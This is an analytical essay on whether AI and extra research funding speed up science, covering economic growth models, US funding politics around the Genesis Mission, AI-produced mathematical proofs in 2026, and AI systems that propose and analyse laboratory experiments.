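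The feedback loop increases the gain in both cases. In the first case, technology initially rises by 3.9%. If output rises by 1% for every 1% gain in technology, research effort goes up by another 3.9%, which raises technology by a further 1.2%. The next round adds 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 5.7%. Better technology also makes it worthwhile for companies to buy more equipment, so output eventually rises by about 1.5% for every 1% gain in technology, which brings the total to 7.5%. The full gain would take many decades because the benefit of each round arrives slowly.

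For the loop to keep going by itself, every 1% gain in technology would have to raise output by at least 3.2% (β/λ = 2.4/0.75). The supply of workers now limits how much output extra machines can add, but this limit would loosen if AI did more of the workers' jobs. In the simplest growth model, the loop reaches the threshold once machines do enough of the work to account for about 69% of all income, compared with roughly a third today. Growth could then become explosive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with others that run through research itself. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that the tasks people still do would slow any acceleration.

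This assumes that a 13% larger budget buys 13% more research, but growth usually raises wages too. That is why Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by wages when they counted researchers. If wages also rise by 13%, the larger budget pays for the same number of people as before, although it buys more equipment and computing. If those make up 40% of research costs, research effort rises by about 5% instead of 13%, and technology ends up only 1.5% higher, before any feedback. Spending a larger share of income on research largely avoids this problem, because the research budget then grows faster than average wages, though it may still push up scientists' pay.

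### What extra money has bought

Congress roughly doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Universities hired researchers and put up buildings, and many more scientists applied for grants. After the budget stopped growing, the share of applications that won funding fell within a few years from around 30% to around 20%. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) concludes that the sudden rise and the slowdown after it disrupted the job market for researchers, and recommends a more gradual increase.

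It is harder to tell what the money produced, because funders favour promising fields that might have done well anyway. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem by using the way the NIH awards grants. Committees organised by scientific topic rank the applications, but separate institutes, most of them responsible for particular diseases, pay for the winners. Two applications of similar quality can therefore get different results depending on which others they compete with, so some research areas receive more money by luck. They found that an extra $10 million in funding led to 2.7 more patents at drug and biotechnology companies.

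At that rate, the doubling would have produced more than 3,500 extra patents a year. But the estimate comes from small differences in funding, and it probably exaggerates the effect of a doubling, because there may not be enough scientists to hire. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that increases in US federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes on pay, and new scientists take years to train, so some of the extra money goes to higher pay for existing scientists rather than to more research. Companies that get no government money have to match the higher pay, so they can afford less research.

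Goolsbee estimated that ignoring the rise in pay can exaggerate the effect of research funding by 30% to 50%. If the same correction applied to a doubling of the research share, S would rise by 67% to 77% instead of 100%, and the long-run gain in technology would be 17% to 20% instead of 24%. Some of this loss should be temporary, because better pay attracts more people into science.

AI that does research could ease the shortage. A funder that wants more scientists has to wait for them to train or outbid someone else, but it can rent more computing power the same day. Chip shortages can also raise prices, but manufacturers can expand supply much faster than universities can train scientists. Economic growth would also translate into research more reliably. Wages rise as technology improves, while the cost of a given amount of computing falls, so even a fixed budget would buy more AI research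 every year. This only helps with tasks that AI can do. If AI analyses the data and people still run the experiments, extra money will push up those people's pay.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government's main programme for AI in science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It is led by the Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, and its goal is to make US research and engineering twice as productive, with twice the impact, within ten years. Energy Secretary Chris Wright suggested at a congressional hearing that success could mean getting $2 trillion worth of research a year for $1 trillion (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). The United States does 29% of the world's R&D, so doubling its research productivity would raise world research effort by 29% and the level of technology by about 8% in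 the long run, twice the first-round gain from a 13% larger economy.

The Genesis Mission's budget is tiny compared with its goal. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) includes research awards, datasets and facilities from more than 15 federal agencies in the $5 billion. Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reports that companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power and access to AI models. Together, these commitments equal less than 1% of annual US R&D spending. The mission could come close to its goal only if its tools spread far beyond the projects it pays for.

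DOE made the first awards, worth $320 million, in December 2025, mostly to start building a shared platform of data, computing power and AI models. In March 2026 it invited research teams to apply for another $293 million. It received more than 5,000 applications and chose 278, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. Fewer than 6% of applications succeeded, so the programme could easily have spent more. But most applicants probably have research jobs already, so extra grants might change what they work on more than how much research they do.

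Twelve larger awards followed in October, worth $159 million in total. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes one that will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that developers can train models on it. RNA is a molecule that cells use to carry genetic instructions, among other things. Such a database could be worth far more to science than it costs, as the Protein Data Bank was when AlphaFold was trained on it.

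For the 2027 budget year, the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing, which would support the Genesis Mission, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft in November 2026 would provide at most $468 million for work related to Genesis, and Congress had not agreed on a final budget by late that month. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting the mission's impact.

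### Money from companies

American businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, according to NCSES, which is 13 times the federal commitment to Genesis. Much of this money presumably went into improving AI products, which helps science only indirectly.

AI companies also support scientists directly, often with free use of their models instead of cash. Anthropic, for example, gives credits to researchers in biology, physics, chemistry and other fields, and is a partner in the Genesis Mission. About 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium by November 2026. A credit is worth less to a laboratory than the same amount of cash, because it can't pay for a technician or a microscope. The credit probably also costs the company less than its listed price, and it may win a future customer. But free computing is less likely than a cash grant to push up scientists'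 pay, so less of its value may be lost in the way Goolsbee described.

Other companies are building automated laboratories, in which robots run experiments and software chooses the next one from the results. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a report from the Washington think tank IFP, names Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI as start-ups that have raised significant capital for this. By October 2025, Lila had raised about $550 million and Periodic $300 million, more than DOE's first two rounds of Genesis funding combined. Investors might otherwise have put this money outside science, so it is more likely to add to total research than money moved within a government budget. But the companies hire from the same limited supply of scientists and have good commercial reasons to keep their results secret.

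### Is AI money replacing other research money?

Much of the Genesis money seems to have come from other research. IFP reports that most of the early funding came from DOE's regular budget, although a 2025 tax and spending law added $150 million for civilian work on AI for science and $115 million for the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, understands that DOE took the $293 million from the budgets of its other research offices, which then had to compete to get it back.

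Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, calls this a "Genesis tax" on the department's other research. Wright replied that the mission takes nothing away, because AI tools are useful in every field. Gil has also rejected reports that research funds are being diverted, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). IFP's account supports Foster's complaint about where the money came from, while Wright's answer is about who benefits from it.

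Moving money can still be worthwhile, but only if the new projects are better. If an AI project yields twice as much research per dollar as the project it replaces, each dollar moved adds as much research as a dollar spent on the old project, while a new dollar would add twice that.

The administration's proposed cuts to other research are much larger than these transfers. It asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine, to around $4 billion in 2027, according to *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026). The NSF's 2026 budget was $8.75 billion, so the cut would remove about $4.75 billion in one year, nearly as much as the government's whole $5 billion commitment to Genesis. DOE's budget request would cut its Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical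 sciences, by $1.1 billion and give the new AI and quantum office $1.2 billion.

Congress has mostly refused to make such deep cuts. For 2026, it cut the NSF's budget by 3.4% and raised the Office of Science's by 1.9%, according to *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* (Zhang, 2026). For 2027, House Republicans proposed a 20% cut to the NSF, while the Senate draft included a modest increase, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026).

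Officials have used AI to defend at least one of the proposed cuts. At the June 2026 hearing, a congressman asked Wright about a proposed 54% cut to DOE's biological and environmental research. According to Zhang, Wright said the money was being moved to where it would have the most impact, and he gave the example of Genesis improving hurricane forecasts. The administration had also proposed closing the research office of the national weather and ocean agency, and members of both parties warned that this would make forecasts less accurate. AI weather models learn from past observations, so they depend on some of the research the administration wanted to cut.

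AI is unlikely to be the original reason for the cuts, though. The administration had proposed similar ones in 2025, months before it launched Genesis. In the budget year that ended that September, research in civilian federal facilities had already fallen by 14%, while research in defence facilities rose by 16%, according to NCSES. The pattern also appears across the OECD, where government research budgets fell by 4.1% after inflation in 2024 and those for energy and the environment fell by 8%, while defence research grew. Pressure on public finances and a shift towards defence explain this better than AI does, although AI has given officials a new argument for cuts they already wanted.

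That argument could become more persuasive as AI improves, and some of the damage would take years to appear. IFP urges DOE to keep funding basic research outside the mission, partly because some fields lack the data or instruments that AI needs. The Protein Data Bank began at a DOE laboratory in the 1970s, long before anyone could have justified it as training data for AI.

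## How much research can AI do by itself in mathematics and computation?

In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics, and they settled many lesser ones after a single prompt. Mathematics suits them because a computer can check many answers within minutes, without any experiment. But people still posed almost all the questions, and they have barely begun to understand some of the answers. So the field as a whole has probably sped up less than one might guess from the number of solved problems.

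### Generating candidates and checking them

In the basic method, a language model proposes many candidate answers, a program scores them, and the model varies the best ones. These steps repeat until the score stops improving.

One example is the puzzle of choosing as many numbers as possible from 1 to 9 so that no three are evenly spaced, as 2, 5 and 8 are. The model can write short programs to build the set instead of guessing it directly. Each program goes through the numbers in some order and keeps each one unless it completes an evenly spaced triple. Its score is how many numbers it keeps.

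| Order in which the program tries the numbers | Numbers it keeps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest to largest | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Odd numbers first, then even | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 4 |
| Alternating between the two ends (1, 9, 2, 8 and so on) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 9 | 5 |

If the model starts with the first two programs and then writes the third as a variation on the first, the system keeps the third and builds the next round on it. No later program can do better, because 5 is the maximum, but showing that takes a proof, and the loop only finds good examples.

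AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, runs this loop on much larger programs, with Gemini models writing the changes. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on a famous algorithm from 1969 needs. The approach works best when the score rises gradually as answers improve, because the system can then tell which failed attempts are worth improving.

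A proof is harder to score, since it is either valid or not. The usual checker is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can confirm every step. A model can draft a proof, see which steps Lean rejects, and try again. A computer can also check a proof much faster than a person can read it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known result of 2026, fills more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). A person reading ten pages a day would need 68 years to finish it. One independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

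Lean can't determine whether a theorem is the one its author meant to prove. If someone mistranslates a conjecture into Lean, a flawless proof may establish something trivial, so people have to check the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had done this in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had vetted this statement and that two separate tools confirmed it matched the theorem in the new proof. This preparation helped volunteers certify 17 million lines of code within a day.

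### What people did and what AI did

The first of the year's famous results, in May, concerned how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that this number can't grow much faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, multiplying the number of points by a million raises the guaranteed number of pairs per point by only 21%. The improvement is small, but the result matters because it overturns an old belief.

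The model produced the whole proof. It was a general-purpose model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. People supplied the question, checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. The model used tools that number theorists already knew well, but nobody had expected them to help with this kind of geometry. Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to the companion paper, says AI can persist with long, difficult arguments without getting overwhelmed. However, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of the experts would have learned far more from a proof that Erdős was right, because such a proof usually needs new ideas that apply elsewhere.

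The next success was also a counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, which turn one list of numbers into another. It says that if the Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, has the same non-zero value everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables for which this is false. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can recover the starting point from the result.

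Checking this takes a short calculation, but finding the map was hard. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, explains that a map of this complexity would normally have to satisfy about 1,300 equations at once, with far fewer numbers to adjust. Brute force was therefore very unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map independently in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the answer.

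The counterexample came without an explanation, but people worked out much of one within days. Tao's explanation starts from the fact that a typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear ones, A × B × C, so it can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways: A × BC, B × AC and C × AB. Multiplying any of these pairs gives the same cubic, which is how three inputs can give the same output. Tao still found one step of the construction miraculous.

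In September OpenAI used far more computing power on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem was whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found such a flow in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

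OpenAI's staff managed the project but didn't do the mathematics. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, with some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others trying to prove the opposite. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe flow without friction, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and used these to guide the group that succeeded.

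People also did some of the groundwork for this kind of result. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a promising way to break the equations. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University spent about a year developing it with language models, and in August they solved a different version of the Euler problem. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about their work. It says its researchers and agents saw none of that work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes the wider worry that scientists may not feel safe using these companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

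The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had produced a smaller result about the same function along the way. By 20 November, Alpöge and Claude had a full proof. Because they worked together, the human contribution is harder to measure than for the unit distance problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude got far ahead near the end.

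Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. But Williams reports that months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If it is correct, AI brought the first proof forward by perhaps a few months, far less than the 24 years implied by Tao's guess.

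Three more results followed within two weeks, and people had a different role in each. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes the team's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas and that the researchers verified, simplified and clarified them.

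In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. An internal model found a counterexample and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The same day, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistical patterns in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

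### Two calculations in physics

Theoretical physics also includes long calculations that people can check without an experiment. One example is calculating a scattering amplitude, a formula physicists use to work out how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. They calculate it in stages called loops, and each extra loop makes the answer more precise but the work much harder. *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You* and earlier posts on the physics blog 4gravitons describe a challenge to AI companies to calculate a six-particle amplitude to nine loops in a simplified theory that physicists use as a testing ground. Some people at Anthropic solved it with Claude Science, a publicly available product.

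Claude succeeded with a method that physicists had developed over several papers, without much guidance and for about $1,000. The blogger, a former researcher in the field, had thought that the usual method would need too much computing power and that success would therefore take a new idea. More than 90% of the computing cost went on running the language model rather than on the calculation itself. Another group got most of the same result at around the same time with much less help from AI.

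Anthropic paid the blogger to write about the result, and the blogger hasn't seen Claude's logs. The answer was easy to verify, though, and the blogger draws a moderate conclusion, that AI can probably solve a problem if you think someone with better programming skills or expertise in another field could. By that standard, AI can now do many projects that would have taken a specialist months. It is less obvious how AI would help with quantum gravity, where the blogger thinks the difficulty is deciding which unpleasant assumptions to accept. The blogger also doubts that AI could have completed the nine-loop calculation six months earlier.

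By March 2026, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had supervised a similar project in which Claude produced a paper on theoretical particle physics after more than 110 drafts. It took two weeks instead of the usual year. That is a speedup of about 26-fold in calendar time, but from a single project with an unusually well-qualified supervisor. Schwartz found Claude fast and tireless but sloppy enough that only an expert could judge whether the work was right. Current models are suited to this kind of problem when the supervisor knows roughly what the calculation should look like and can catch the errors.

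A correct calculation may still be uninteresting. Before the nine-loop result, 4gravitons dismissed AI's work on amplitudes as student-level. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Demonstrates AI’s Capacity for Frontier Theoretical Physics*, Schwartz says that language models lack "taste" and suggests that they may need something like graduate school before they attempt the most open-ended problems. Even so, Schwartz has argued that AI could give physics 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one. Physics World reports that Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, strongly disagreed, arguing that good physics depends on asking questions.

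### Do more solved problems mean faster mathematics?

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 are complete solutions and another 27% cover special cases. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so AI's success no longer depends mainly on finding them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

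Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000 counting the failures, which is at most a month or two of a mathematician's pay. The Navier–Stokes proof cost far more. Simon Willison calculates that OpenAI's whole September effort would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The successful part used about 43% of the output, which would have cost $6.5 million. The most famous problem on a list may therefore cost thousands of times as much to solve as a typical one.

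Checking that the October results are correct is manageable. They fill 719 manuscripts, 300 of which have their main result in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). If an expert needs two weeks to check each of the other 419, the total is 16 years of work, which a few hundred mathematicians could finish in weeks. The checks are needed because there are real errors. Within two days, OpenAI had removed three papers because of a wrong sign and revised more than a dozen others. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

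Understanding the results will take longer, and mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams writes that "the end goal must always be human understanding". On that view, a proof nobody has read has contributed very little. But a result can be useful before people understand it, as when an engineer uses a faster algorithm or an AI system builds on an earlier proof. If AI can also pick up new ideas quickly and apply them across the subject, one person's good idea now has much more effect than it used to. Roman Sauer, for instance, found a favourite technique from two recent human papers in AI solutions to two very different problems.

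The supply of good questions may be a tighter limit. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor, found that the October list covered nearly all the major open problems in Wu's field, part of group theory. Henry Wilton points out that mathematicians had built up that stock of problems over decades and used it to set goals and measure progress. If AI solves stated problems much faster than anyone can think of worthwhile new ones, the current rate of solving them can't last. In terms of the idea production function, mathematics would get a large level gain and then slow down.

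There are two reasons to expect something better. First, solutions often suggest new questions. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, asked whether it had taught people something about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". He expected number theorists to look at other problems in geometry as a result. Second, AI might learn to pose questions itself. Claude's August result about the Riemann function is a small step towards this because nobody had asked for it, although it came from work on a question that people had set.

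Another difficulty is that solving more problems has changed the value of each solution. Aaronson wrote in November that an AI-assisted quantum computing paper by Yupan Liu would have been one of the top results of 2025, yet he had almost forgotten it only days after it appeared. Some of this is a change in fashion and doesn't make the theorem less valuable. But if AI solves the problems that suit it, and those are on average less important than the ones people would have picked, counting solutions will exaggerate progress. Leech and colleagues note that the October results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems, but AI systems compiled that ranking.

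Even very important theorems may do little for technology. According to Plus Magazine, the Navier–Stokes result doesn't affect the practical uses of the equations, such as weather forecasting. Mathematicians were already confident that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and they had explored what would follow from it in hundreds of papers and books. The proof makes those results unconditional, but most of the consequences that people could think of were already known. Any larger benefit would have to come from new methods in the proof, and Williams reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell how useful the methods are.

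Suppose the fields in which computers can check most results account for 2% of the world's research effort, and AI makes them ten times as productive. Total research effort (S) would then rise by 18%. If extra research in these fields did as much for technology as the same amount of other research, which is a generous assumption, technology would end up about 5% higher in the long run. That is roughly the same gain as from the 7 hours a week that scientists say AI assistants save them. Better algorithms are the results most likely to help technology that much, because companies can use them at once, including to make AI cheaper to train and run.

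## Can AI run laboratory research?

AI systems can already do much of the thinking in a laboratory project, including deciding what to test and analysing the data. People or purpose-built robots still have to run the experiments, which often take days or weeks, whereas a computer can check many mathematical results in minutes. Most of AI's laboratory findings so far are early results, such as a drug that works on cells in a dish.

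### Who does each step?

Laboratory research is a cycle in which scientists read the literature, propose and rank hypotheses, design a test, run it, analyse the result and choose the next test. AI's share of this work varies a lot between projects.

Robin is a group of language-model agents from the nonprofit FutureHouse. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues used it to look for drugs against dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) introduced the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (2026), Shanehsazzadeh had Claude design proteins that attach to chosen targets.

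| Step | Robin | A-Lab | Claude's protein design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the literature | AI | Models trained on published recipes | AI, starting from a reading list |
| Propose and rank candidates | AI | Calculations of which materials are stable | AI |
| Design the test | AI outlined it, people worked out the details | Software | People |
| Run the test | People | Robots, with people fixing faults | Two outside laboratories |
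| Analyse the result | AI, with instructions from experts | Software, later rechecked by people | The laboratories and Anthropic |
| Choose the next test | AI suggested, people decided | Software | No second round |

Only the A-Lab can complete the research loop without people handling the samples, and it can do so because it works with one kind of material. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found only nine that close the whole loop. In seven of them, a computer program judges the results. Physical experiments validated the loop in only one, a materials system from 2020 called CAMEO, which doesn't use a language model. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to framing problems and judging results even as AI takes over more of the steps in between.

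### From hypotheses to tested drugs

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a team of Gemini agents that specialises in proposing and ranking hypotheses. One agent proposes hypotheses, another criticises them, a third runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, and a fourth combines and improves the winners.

Robin also ranks its ideas by tournament. A language model compares two drug candidates at a time, and a formula turns the wins and losses into a strength for each. If one candidate has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the first should win 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of their contests. Thirty candidates make 435 possible pairs, and Robin compares 300 of them, chosen at random. When Ghareeb and colleagues repeated the same comparison, the model made the same choice 88% of the time and human experts only 61%. The model could still be consistently wrong, and *Autonomous Research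 Agents* warns that a system that keeps whatever its own AI judge prefers ends up following the judge's biases, so an independent test is worth much more than a high ranking.

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, ran such a test on drugs for liver scarring. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that he asked Co-Scientist for three existing drugs and picked two himself. In live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's three worked and neither of Peltz's did. The best, a cancer drug called vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring. The test is weak evidence that AI picks drugs better than Peltz, because if two of the five drugs work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by luck 3 times in 10.

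In another test, two microbiologists at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* reports that the system gave them their own hypothesis, along with several that were not very good. They came to see it as a very powerful search engine that had put together clues already in the literature. Experts chose the question and sorted the answers, and Google Research says expert guidance was part of all its early laboratory tests of the system.

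Robin carried out more of the research cycle. Its agents read 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms behind the eye disease, and settled on one, in which cells at the back of the eye fail to clear away waste. After reading about 400 papers on this, they suggested 30 existing drugs that might help. People tested the top five, using fluorescent beads because they were easier to get than the eye material Robin had recommended. They gave the data to Robin, which analysed it and suggested more drugs. People tested ten of those, and ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, worked best.

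Robin calculated that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold, while a human analyst calculated a 1.75-fold increase from the same data. The analyst also subtracted background signal, but there was very little of it, so this doesn't obviously explain the gap. The drug helped in both analyses, but someone deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial would want to know which number is right.

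The idea wasn't entirely new either. Robin had found a paper showing that a similar drug helps these cells clear waste, and connected it to a disease that nobody had proposed treating with such drugs for that reason. Connections like this can be valuable, because a drug with a known safety record can reach patients sooner. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) fairly describes Robin's and Co-Scientist's hypotheses as largely straightforward predictions that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. The drugs still have to pass preclinical tests and clinical trials, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) points out.

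### Analysing the data

Robin's successor, Kosmos, concentrates on data that people have already collected. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and for up to 12 hours Kosmos alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run. The paper describes seven findings, of which three reproduced existing results and four were new.

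Collaborating scientists estimated that a run did about six months of their own work. The team also made an estimate of 4.1 months by allowing 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers (375 hours) and two hours for each of 166 data analyses (332 hours). More than half of that saving comes from reading papers that a human expert would mostly have skipped, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that reading counts as work.

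Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis but only 57.9% for those that combined data and literature into an interpretation. The interpretations are the main reason to read such a report. These results are from 2025, and *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version that discusses the approach with its users and is in use at several drug companies.

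Even perfect analysis can't provide information that is missing from the data. In one run, Kosmos analyzed data on chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the cells were recycling certain molecules instead of making new ones. The data showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment. Testing the conclusion would require another experiment on mice to measure how quickly the amounts change.

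AI analysis of routine measurements is already close to professional work. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw files on a chemical sample and asked it to identify the contents and measure their purity. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and found a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report took four days, but most of that time was probably waiting, since a chemist usually needs only 30 to 60 minutes per sample.

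### Choosing the next experiment

Software that chooses experiments needs a predicted result for each option and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose a laboratory is looking for a battery material, and its best sample so far scores 70 for how well it conducts ions. A model trained on the earlier samples predicts the scores of three untried recipes.

| Recipe | Predicted score | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Chance of beating 70 | Expected gain |
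|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 2 | 84% | 2.2 |
| B | 68 | 10 | 42% | 3.1 |
| C | 55 | 8 | 3% | 0.1 |

The expected gain is the average improvement over 70, counting any score below 70 as no improvement. For a predicted score μ with uncertainty σ, it is

(μ − 70) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − 70)/σ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the normal distribution. Recipe A will probably beat the record, but only by a little. Recipe B will probably fail, but it could score 80 or more, so the software tests B first. If B scores only 60, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and the software moves on to A. Statisticians call this approach Bayesian optimisation.

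People can limit which experiments the software may choose. *AIMBio-Mat* (2026), a design for a materials research platform, restricts it to permitted, safe experiments and lets an expert accept, reject or question each suggestion. People also decide in advance which ingredients to vary and what to score. Software searching for a battery material, for example, will find the best one in that range, but it won't flag an unexpected by-product that is more interesting.

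### Robot laboratories and the dispute over new materials

Automated laboratories are older than today's language models. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues, then at Aberystwyth University, presented Adam, a robot that proposed which yeast genes were responsible for certain enzymes, grew yeast to test its hypotheses, and analysed the results. People then confirmed its findings by hand. Language models made such systems easier to instruct. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and write the code for the equipment that ran them.

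The A-Lab became famous that year for reporting that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempts in 17 days. Its robots mix powders, heat them and scan the product with X-rays. Software compares the scan with the pattern expected from the target material. If they don't match, it tries another recipe.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues disputed the claim in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). Computer predictions usually give each kind of atom its own fixed place in the crystal. In many real materials, however, different metals share the same places at random, and the two arrangements may be hard to tell apart with X-rays. They concluded that two thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

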